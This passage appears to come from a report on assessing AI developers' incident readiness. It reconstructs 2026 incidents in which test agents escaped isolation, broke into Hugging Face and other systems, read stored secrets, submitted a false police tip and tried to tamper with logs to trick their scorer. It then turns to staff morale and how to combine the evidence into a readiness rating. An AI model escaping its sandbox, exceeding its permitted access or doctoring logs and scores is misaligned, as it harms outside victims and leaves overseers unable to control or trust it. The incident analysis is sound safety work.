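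The people who would make the decisions in a real incident may also be missing from an exercise. If the chief operating officer would have to approve a restart but sends an assistant to the exercise, the developer learns how the assistant would decide. It can make sense to send a deputy sometimes, because the chief operating officer may be on a plane when an incident happens, but the developer then has to give the deputy the same authority in a real incident. The assessor can compare the attendance list with the names in the emergency plan.

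The most common failure may be that nobody makes the corrections after an exercise. FEMA advises organisations to track every correction until it is complete and to check that it worked. The assessor can pick the three oldest corrections on the list and ask for proof. A note that somebody has "updated the guidance" shows only that a document changed. If the correction was to let the cloud host's duty officer isolate machines without waiting for an executive, the assessor can call the officer that night, with the manager's permission, and time how long the officer takes to isolate one.

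## Real incidents of 2026 as tests of readiness

To use a real incident as a test of readiness, an assessor first establishes six dates: when the incident started, when the developer discovered it, when the developer contained it, and when the developer told the affected parties, the government and the public. The time to detect runs from the start to discovery, the time to contain from discovery to containment, and the time to notify from discovery to each notice.

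Suppose two developers each tell a hospital about an intrusion 60 days after it began. One took 59 days to notice the intrusion and called the hospital the next day, so it needs better monitoring. The other noticed on the first day but spent 59 days deciding what to say, so better monitoring wouldn't help.

The date of discovery is the hardest to establish, because staff may see something odd weeks before anyone recognises it as an incident. The assessor should record both dates.

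### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them complete the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other services.

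OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents on a shared software service, and that agents were using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. As with the intelligence before Pearl Harbor, different people knew different parts of what had happened, and when the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the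 message board.

Hugging Face recognised the attack first. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitor flagged unusual activity inside the company's research network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own role when it heard that Hugging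 Face had already revoked the credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

Containment took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of unreleased models that had driven most of the attack. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

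How fast OpenAI looks depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May: staff notice unauthorised internet use | About 54 days |
| 27 June: responders find the message board | 22 days |
| 5 July: responders find that agents control the shared service | 14 days |
| 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face | 8 days |
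| 19 July: the last alert | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 22 days are the most informative, because on 27 June the monitor worked, responders understood roughly what they were looking at, and somebody decided not to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision probably looks worse now than it was, since nobody could have known that Hugging Face would be the target. But the responders didn't have to predict the target, because on the severity scale described earlier, significant uninstructed action by an agent is enough for Level 2, which gives the duty engineer 15 minutes to stop it.

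### Other incidents and their intervals

The dates for other cases are less complete. A dash marks an unknown date or interval.

| Case | Start | Developer discovers it | Affected parties told | Public disclosure | Start to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | — | — (84 days from start to notice) |
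| Anthropic: three organisations | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic: fourth cybersecurity case | January | August | — | — | 6 to 8 months | — |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | October | About 4 months for the first | At most about 2 weeks |
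| Google: three companies | May | — | — | — | — (about 4 months from start to confirmation) | — |

The Medicare and Google intervals are less certain than the others because they come from the Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar, not from the companies' own reports. The Medicare figure also combines the delay in discovering the access with the delay in reporting it. If OpenAI discovered the access in early September, its monitoring was slow, but if it discovered the access in June, it withheld the news from the Australian government for most of the summer. The article counts Meta among the four developers with disclosed cases but gives no dates for it.

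Anthropic's first three cases happened during tests in which its Claude models had to find hidden text by breaking into fictional companies' computers. The models reached real ones instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most serious result as access to one organisation's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

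In a smaller incident, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. It was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came across a police form about the case, and it wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

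Another Anthropic model submitted one US visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. The State Department processed none of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

### Who noticed, and whether they could report it

Of the cases in the table, only the attack on Hugging Face is known to have been discovered by the victim. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach after its July review had noticed nothing. Philadelphia's spam filter stopped the false tip, but the police didn't know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them. Claude had published the malicious package on PyPI, a public registry, which removed it automatically after about an hour, before Anthropic knew that the model had internet access. The defences in these last two cases limited the harm but didn't alert Anthropic.

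Outsiders have found some problems before the developers announced them. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a failure involving contractors on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. So at least one outsider reached someone at Anthropic who acted on the report.

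Reporting is harder when the victim can't tell whose agent it is dealing with. When OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face said the address of an OpenAI machine had appeared in its own investigation. If Hugging Face's staff had recognised the address earlier and known whom to call, OpenAI might have learned of its role before 20 July. Developers could make reporting easier by publishing the network addresses their test agents use and an emergency contact. Agents that relay their traffic through other people's machines would still be hard to trace.

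### Whether the evidence survived

Both companies kept enough records to reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI saved the compromised service's storage on 5 July, before knowing how much it would need that data, and later traced the agents' first known unauthorised file back to 20 April. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence was well preserved, but this leaves open why nobody had run the search in May.

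Outsiders could also use the records to check some of OpenAI's account. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Two of them came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary published a day later, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the program that scored their tests. Investigators could not have relied on the records if the agents had been able to edit all of them.

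Victims may have lost their evidence by the time they learned of the incidents. If Services Australia kept its access logs for the 90 days that the Mitiga executive calls typical, it had six days left to save the records from 18 June when it was told. With the same retention period, an organisation that an Anthropic model had entered in January would have deleted its logs months before August. Developers should therefore warn victims to preserve logs even before they finish investigating.

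### Whether the corrections held

OpenAI's first correction failed within two days. Responders blocked the weakness they knew about and had the rebuilt service running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents were back on the internet through a different weakness at 00:06 on 8 July. The repair may have been sound, and the service would have passed a test that replayed only the earlier incident, but the agents were still free to look for another route.

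On 26 August OpenAI published a much broader set of corrections, including tighter network isolation, wider monitoring of what models write as they reason, and tools for stopping all tests of a given type at once. The company also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the on-call staff did not stop the test after the alert on 27 June. The new rule that responders must pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes is therefore more relevant to that failure than the monitoring.

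On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had announced the tighter isolation 25 days earlier, so the correction was either incomplete or ineffective. The response looks better. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and by 25 September it had disclosed the incident and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI paused far more than it had on 5 July, when it repaired one service and resumed testing two days later.

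Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, as soon as it found suspicious transcripts and before it had confirmed any incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check, introduced later, that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also scanned other recent tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the test environments. A working log should include near-misses like these.

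But the July review had missed a set of transcripts, and in August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Also in August, when the company was already alert to such problems, its test model submitted the 19 visa applications. The July corrections concerned tests that were supposed to be offline, so they might not have affected a model that was allowed to visit websites.

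Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic stopped using some public tests and moved others offline after finding those cases. Anthropic also restricted what models can do with some of their internet tools. An assessor could check the new restrictions by seeing whether a model can submit a harmless copy of a government form.

### Comparing the delays with the law

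Most of these delays probably broke no AI reporting deadline in the United States. California's law was in force but applies to few of the cases, and New York's had not yet taken effect. Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* lists major cyberattacks and loss of control among the incidents that developers must report under California's law, while ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says it requires reports only in cases of physical harm. On ITPro's narrower reading, developers would not have to report a false tip in a spam folder or the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might still qualify under the separate provision on models that deceive their developers, because agents tried to tamper with logs, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

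The EU's voluntary code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI published its first account a day after recognising its role, so it had time to meet that limit, although it is less clear whether the code covers an unreleased model. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it. If either state law had applied, that would have been within California's 15-day limit but well outside New York's 72-hour limit.

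These deadlines don't start until discovery, so a developer that searched its records once a year could take almost a year to find an intrusion and still report it on time. The reports may also go to the wrong place, since a filing with California's Office of Emergency Services would not have alerted Services Australia to check its logs.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. UA.News notes that the report of this requirement specified no monitoring or penalties. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that eight days later Jay Clayton, who heads the government's new Super Intelligence Force, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration.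 His group's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Until the government sets a time limit, an assessor can't say whether a company has met the requirement.

### The companies' explanations and the replies

OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face was a side effect of models trying to solve their tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This helps explain why the agents acted as they did, but not why people let the test continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and the decision of 27 June supports that reading.

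The independent investigation can't settle the matter, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the warnings in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, as well as the response from 19 July onwards. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for independence. He wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes in which outsiders could run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The interviews matter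 most for judging readiness, because a transcript of an agent's actions doesn't show what the on-call engineer believed.

Anthropic says that its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they mistook real companies for parts of a simulation. This is a fair account of some of the behaviour, but it is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, yet did not stop the attack. A misconfiguration explains how the incidents started but not why they went unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have monitored the test logs in real time and reviewed them more thoroughly.

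Members of Congress made a similar point in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar. They objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is accurate in that no victim had complained, but a competitor's incident prompted it.

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic replied that its newly disclosed cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems true, but the false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the model could have submitted a more damaging one. Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, so faster notification would have shortened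 the delay by at most nine days.

### The incidents that nobody has counted

Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year. One detects 30 and discloses all of them, while the other detects four and discloses two. The first would look worse, although it is much better prepared. A rising count can mean that agents are misbehaving more, that companies are looking harder, or that they have become more willing to publish what they find.

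The executive who counted roughly 30 disclosed cases believes the true number is probably over 80, based on his own tally of laboratory reports and other documented instances. The article doesn't list the cases, so readers can't check the higher figure. Even a complete tally of documented cases would omit those that nobody has noticed.

Recent incidents also seem to have shorter detection times than they will once all the cases are known, because a developer can calculate a detection time only after it has found the incident. In December 2026, the data include an incident that began in October if the developer found it within weeks, but not if the developer won't find it until March.

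Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If the first catch has *a* fish, the second has *b*, and *m* are in both, the estimate is *ab/m*. An assessor might apply this method to Anthropic's searches. The July review found three incidents, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found those three and the one from January. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, which suggests that none remain unfound.

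The method assumes that every incident has a similar chance of being found and that the two searches are independent, but neither assumption holds here. The searches looked for signs that models had reached the internet. This is a sensible way to find a leak in a sealed test, but it works poorly for finding a false tip from a model that was supposed to be browsing. Anthropic also found the tip and the visa applications, so the estimate of four was too low for unauthorised actions as a whole. The company drew a more cautious conclusion from a different lapse. After finding that it had run chats with contractors without its usual filters against biological weapons, it said the discovery made similar problems more likely.

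An assessor who wants a better estimate can ask a second team to search the same records for a different sign, such as complaints from outsiders, unexplained payments or submitted forms. The assessor can also plant ten harmless incidents in the records. If the searchers find only six, they have probably missed some real incidents too.

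## Morale and the willingness to act

OpenAI's on-call staff may have let the cybersecurity test continue on 27 June because they misjudged the danger, or because they were reluctant to halt expensive work on a suspicion. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but an assessor needs to know, because better training can correct a misjudgement but may not make staff less reluctant. A developer can have every tool it needs and still fail because people don't come when called, keep a worry to themselves, or don't dare to stop a costly system.

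### Moral forces

Armies discuss this problem as morale, which roughly means people's readiness to keep doing their part when it is hard. Clausewitz compares physical force to the wooden handle of a weapon and "moral" force, meaning spirit and will, to the polished metal in Book III of *On War*. He adds that moral forces can "neither be brought into numbers nor into classes", and that their effects are too fused with physical ones to separate. If he is right, an assessor can't rate a developer's tools and morale separately and then add the scores.

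In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, the sociologists Shils and Janowitz (1948) drew heavily on interrogations of prisoners to explain why most German units kept fighting when the war was plainly lost. They concluded that a soldier's will to fight depended mainly on his "primary group", the squad or section he lived with, and much less on political belief. He fought on as long as the group fed, respected and protected him, and was more likely to surrender when it broke up.

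The historian Stephen Fritz points out that Shils and Janowitz did not dismiss ideology entirely. They described a hard core of convinced Nazis, 10 to 15 per cent of the enlisted men, who helped to hold units together. Omer Bartov later objected that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed small groups faster than soldiers could form them, yet the army fought on. He gave more weight to indoctrination and brutal discipline. Loyalty to comrades is therefore probably one of several reasons soldiers keep fighting. For an AI developer, it is a reason to have the people who will respond to an incident together work together beforehand.

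American researchers tested whether soldiers' reported morale predicted how they later fared in combat. Stouffer (1949) acknowledges in *The American Soldier* that griping might be a healthy outlet rather than a bad sign. One study compared the attitudes of 12,295 men before the Normandy landings with their companies' later non-battle casualties, many of them psychological. According to an essay by the Social Science Research Council, the three companies with the worst attitudes in a regiment had, on average, over 50 per cent more of these casualties than the three with the best. In a companion study, platoon leaders gave better combat ratings to men who had earlier shown better attitudes.

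Even a crude questionnaire could rank companies usefully, so Clausewitz was too pessimistic about measuring morale. However, a bad commander might have caused both the poor attitudes and the casualties, and then improving the men's attitudes would have changed little. The researchers also found that attitudes and efficiency deteriorated after a few months of combat, so a survey taken before a long emergency may soon be out of date.

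### Making will assessable

*Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study, found that the US military considered will extremely important but had no agreed definition of it, and that most war games left it out or used minor proxies. When the researchers added will to simulated battles, the outcomes always changed. This shows that the simulation was sensitive to the added factors, but not that the researchers had weighted them correctly.

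RAND defines the will to fight as "the disposition and decision to fight, act, or persevere when needed". Its model has 29 factors at five levels, from the individual to society. *Structuring Cultural Analyses* (Connable, 2022), by the model's lead author, describes how analysts gather evidence on each factor, explain its effect in writing, and record what they still don't know. They also judge how quickly each factor can change, and so check food supplies more often than national culture. A developer could similarly check its responders' fatigue every week and its managers' attitude to bad news every year.

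Connable acknowledges that the model can explain will but not measure it quantitatively. He still suggests a chart that scores each factor from 1 to 20 and calls this a ratio scale, which would mean that a team scoring 10 has twice as much of a factor as a team scoring 5, a claim nobody could justify. The scores are useful for finding weak spots, and an assessor should keep the written evidence beside them.

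Two of Connable's cases show how impressions of morale can mislead. Before the Battle of Verdun in 1916, German intelligence mistook French troop rotations for desertions and saw that captured Frenchmen were demoralised, as prisoners usually are. Germany's chief of staff expected a quick French collapse, but the French held for ten months. In 1968 an American general called South Vietnam's 18th Division "miserable". In 1975, with some support, it held off a force three times its size near Xuan Loc while the country was collapsing. An assessor risks similar mistakes by interviewing only people who have resigned from a developer or by relying on an old reputation.

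### France in 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and people have blamed French morale ever since. Marc Bloch, a historian who served as a captain in the French army, wrote *Strange Defeat* that summer. In a passage reprinted in APHG's *Découvrir L'Étrange Défaite dans la BD Marc Bloch, l'historien combattant* (2026), he mocks the generals for blaming parliament, the troops, the British and traitors rather than themselves. He names the high command's incapacity as the direct cause of the defeat, and traces that incapacity to French society as a whole, including its politicians, employers, unions and teachers. He also thought that the Germans had worked at a faster pace than French headquarters could follow.

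In *Strange Victory* (2000), the Harvard historian Ernest May asked why Germany won rather than why France lost. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argues that neither moral decay nor military ineffectiveness explains the result. France expected the main attack in central Belgium and sent its best forces there, while the Germans came through the Ardennes. According to Talking Points Memo, May attributes the defeat to an intelligence failure. German planners had tested the attack in war games, in which an intelligence officer played the French commanders and reacted as slowly as he expected them to. The French did not regularly test their assumptions about the enemy in this way, and they were slow to respond once those assumptions proved false.

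The casualties fit May's account better than the claim that French soldiers would not fight. BookPage puts French losses at about 124,000 dead and 200,000 wounded, and says most units reportedly fought gallantly. More recent estimates of the dead are closer to 60,000, still a heavy loss for six weeks. According to *America* magazine's review of *Strange Victory*, May also says that the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, cared more about force structure than readiness. In Betts's terms, Gamelin was building structural readiness for a later war while neglecting operational readiness for the imminent one.

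The reviewer in *America*, a Jesuit magazine, objects that May leaves out the political and moral side, particularly the confrontations among French leaders. The complaint is fair, but it concerns the armistice rather than the battle. Intelligence failures and slow decisions may explain why France lost in May, while the leaders' will may help explain why they asked for an armistice in June instead of fighting on from North Africa. Bloch and May also agree more than their titles suggest, since both blame commanders who could not keep up.

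Morale could also fail because of false information. On the evening of 13 May, soldiers of the French 55th Division near Sedan fled after hearing that German tanks were at Bulson, behind their front line. No German tank had yet crossed the river. This was a failure of morale, but a reliable report might have prevented it.

The dispute suggests that assessors should not infer poor morale from a poor result. If a developer takes five hours to stop its agents, its staff may have been timid, or nobody may have told them that the agents had reached the internet. An assessor can ask whether braver people with the same information, authority and tools would have acted sooner. A morale survey from before the incident is much better evidence than what people recall afterwards, when they know how it ended.

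### Who comes when called

Civilian researchers have mostly studied willingness to respond, the share of people who would do their assigned emergency task when called on. *Local public health workers' perceptions toward responding to an influenza pandemic* (Balicer, Omer and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 308 employees of three Maryland health departments and found that nearly half were likely not to report for duty during a pandemic. Clinical staff had 2.5 times the odds of reporting that technical and support staff had. The strongest predictor was a worker's belief that their own role was important, which raised the odds more than ninefold.

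Later surveys found more willingness. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* collected 1,835 survey responses in three states in 2006 and 2007 and found that 16 per cent of the workers were unwilling to respond to a pandemic regardless of its severity. In 2009, *Gauging U.S. Emergency Medical Services Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* found that 12 per cent of 586 emergency medical workers would not report for duty if asked, and 7 per cent would not if required. But 52 per cent would stay away if they might infect their families. In both surveys, the workers most willing to respond thought the threat was serious and felt able to do something about it.

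These figures depend so much on the question and the setting that none of them would transfer to an AI developer. A review of 43 studies by Yumiko Aoyagi and colleagues (2015) found willingness ranging from 23 to 96 per cent. People may also act differently from how they say they will. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the New Orleans police said that about 249 officers, roughly 15 per cent of the force, had left their posts without permission. Some of them may have been stranded. A call-out record that doesn't distinguish people who refused to come from those who were unable to will suggest the wrong remedy.

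A response plan can be fragile even when each person is likely to respond. If an AI incident needs three specialists and the developer has only three, each with an 84 per cent chance of responding, the chance that all three respond is 0.84³, or 59 per cent. With five specialists, the chance that at least three respond is about 97 per cent. If each specialist's chance of responding is 50 per cent, these figures fall to 12.5 per cent with three specialists and 50 per cent with five. The calculation assumes that absences are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, the incident cut off power to the suburb where most of the specialists live.

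### Speaking up

Responders who turn up may still not voice their concerns. Frances Milliken and colleagues (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with their bosses at least once. Many feared being seen as troublemakers.

Reviewers surveyed crew members on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in March 2010, weeks before an explosion there killed 11 people. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, 46 per cent of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers still judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. The survey can't prove that fear contributed to the explosion, but an average rating would have hidden a warning that managers could have followed up.

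Training people to speak up may not be enough. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on challenging colleagues either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended it beforehand spoke up no more than the others. Changing how senior colleagues react to challenges from junior ones might help more.

### Dissent inside AI developers

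AI developers rarely publish staff surveys, so outsiders know little about how confident employees are that their company could handle an incident. Most of the public evidence comes from people who left or signed open letters. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. The same month, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had risked losing their vested shares if they did not sign agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these agreements.

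In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. The July 2026 employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the speed of AI development.

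Letters like these show that some employees are willing to disagree with their industry in public. Because people choose whether to sign, the number of signatories doesn't measure how many of their colleagues agree. A signature also doesn't show that someone would stop a training run while alone at night with a manager objecting over the phone.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training machines and notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous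 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An assessor can ask five people in different jobs which channel they would use and whether they believe it is anonymous.

Few AI companies let outsiders check their whistleblowing rules. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies it assessed, had published its full policy. Publishing a policy is useful, but staff will judge it by what happened to people who used it.

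### Daring to stop a costly system

Someone with formal authority to halt a run may suffer personally for using it. Suppose a false alarm costs a developer $50,000 and a missed incident costs it $5 million. By the rule given earlier, the developer's threshold for stopping is a 1 per cent probability of serious harm. The duty engineer expects a false alarm to damage her reputation, and thinks a missed incident would hurt her only five times as much, because her colleagues would share the blame. Her own threshold is therefore 20 per cent. When the probability is between 1 and 20 per cent, the developer would want her to stop the run, but she has a reason not to.

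Managers can narrow this gap by promising in writing that nobody will suffer for a halt made in good faith, and keeping that promise even after an expensive mistake. They can also make stopping the default. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops unless they resolve the problem before the car reaches a set point. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the responder similarly doesn't have to find the courage to stop an agent.

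A board's authority can also fail if staff reject its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. A board that orders an unpopular halt could meet similar resistance, although this dispute was not about halting a run and the employees may have acted from loyalty, conviction or concern for their shares. In September 2024 OpenAI said that its board's safety committee could, with the full board, delay a model's launch. An assessor should ask whether staff would carry out such an order and who can give one in the middle of the night.

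### Telling healthy dissent from low morale

Frequent complaints from a developer's staff may mean that the developer is in trouble, or that staff expect someone to listen. Amy Edmondson found a similar ambiguity in a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units. The units with better leadership had higher rates of detected errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes, not that they made more of them.

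The number of complaints, like the number of disclosed incidents, is a poor guide, so the assessor should follow what happened to each one. Suppose two developers each record 30 safety objections in a year. The first answers 28 within two weeks, changes its plans in nine cases, and can show that most of the objectors still work there and some have been promoted. The second answers six, changes nothing, and loses four objectors, two of whom repeat their concerns to a newspaper. Dissent looks healthy at the first developer, but staff at the second have learned that the internal channel doesn't work, and they may file only ten objections the next year because they have given up on it.

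The content of objections also helps to gauge morale. Someone who says "The monitor doesn't cover the new test machines, and I'd like two days to fix it" expects the work to improve, while a colleague who says nothing ever changes and has stopped answering night calls probably does not. Resignations are harder to interpret because people also leave for money or to start companies. A cluster of resignations in one safety team, with the same reason given in private exit interviews, is more worrying than a higher rate spread across the company.

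A lack of objections deserves as much attention as objections do. A team that raises none in a year of fast-changing work may be content, but it may also be afraid to speak up or too busy to look for problems.

### Measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Whether people would come, speak up and stop a run, and what would prevent them | Staff doubt the anonymity, or managers press for good scores |
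| Unannounced call-out | Who answers, how soon, and whether they can start their task | It tests one night, and a drill carries no danger |
| Record of halts | Every halt requested, granted or refused, with the reason and the later outcome | People make requests informally, or learn not to make them |
| Staged doubtful alarm | Whether the duty engineer stops a test run while a manager urges her to continue | Staff may feel tricked, and word gets round |

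Survey results can mislead when many people don't reply. Suppose 24 of a developer's 40 responders answer and 22 of them say they would come. That is 92 per cent of those who answered, but the share of all 40 could be anywhere from 55 per cent, if none of the other 16 would come, to 95 per cent, if all of them would. In a team of four, answers are easy to trace to individuals even without names, so an outsider should collect them and report only combined results.

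Call-outs show how people act, but a few of them give only a rough estimate. If 17 of 20 people respond within 15 minutes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 95 per cent. Repeated calls at 03:00 would narrow the interval but exhaust the people whose morale the assessor wants to measure. Four small call-outs a year, with time off afterwards, would be a reasonable compromise.

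An assessor should start with the refusals in the record of halts. A refusal may have been correct, but the record should name the person who refused and give a reason that still makes sense. If the record shows no requests, the staged alarm can help show whether nothing needed halting that year or staff were afraid to ask. Senior managers must approve that test in advance, use a harmless run, and tell the engineer immediately afterwards that it was a test. They should also thank her if she stopped the run, since the rest of the staff will hear how they treated her.

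### Where the military comparison fails

Military morale usually means persevering with the mission, but an AI incident often calls for abandoning the task, so high morale may make the response worse. A close team that believes in its model and has worked for months towards a launch may be the least willing to stop the launch, and members may cover for a colleague's mistake out of the same loyalty that Shils and Janowitz found in German squads. An assessor should therefore not count enthusiasm for the company's goals as willingness to respond. Clear aims help, because staff who know that a halt can serve the company's purpose need not see it as a defeat.

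An engineer also has less to lose than a soldier, who risks death and can't lawfully leave. The engineer risks a promotion or valuable shares and can resign at any time. Resignation may be an honourable protest, but it can deprive a developer of its best responders shortly before it needs them. Most AI responders can also work from home without endangering their families, so the health workers' fears would seldom apply. They might apply in the worst cases, such as an attack that cuts off water and power, when an engineer may have to choose between responding to the incident and looking after her children.

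Finally, soldiers in battle generally know they are in one, whereas many AI incidents begin as an odd line in a log. Responders need the courage to risk looking foolish over something that will probably turn out to be nothing.

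## Combining the evidence into a readiness rating

An assessor may have mixed evidence: a complete response plan, a monitor that missed some planted events, a good exercise score, a real incident that went badly, and a survey in which most staff say they would come when called. The assessor has to combine this evidence into one rating, and a board or regulator should be able to see how.

It helps to start from a specific claim, such as "This developer can contain a Level 3 incident within an hour at any time of the week." The assessor lists the steps the claim depends on and records the best evidence for each. Four rules, written down before the evidence arrives, make the result easier to check:

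- A document can lower a rating but can't raise it without a test.
- If a real incident contradicts an exercise, the incident counts for more until the developer has fixed the problem and retested.
- A step that nobody has tested is "unknown", which is not a pass.
- The rating and the assessor's confidence in it are separate entries.

A second assessor should then rate the same evidence without seeing the first rating. If the two often disagree, the rules are probably too vague.

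### Checklists, maturity scales and performance statements

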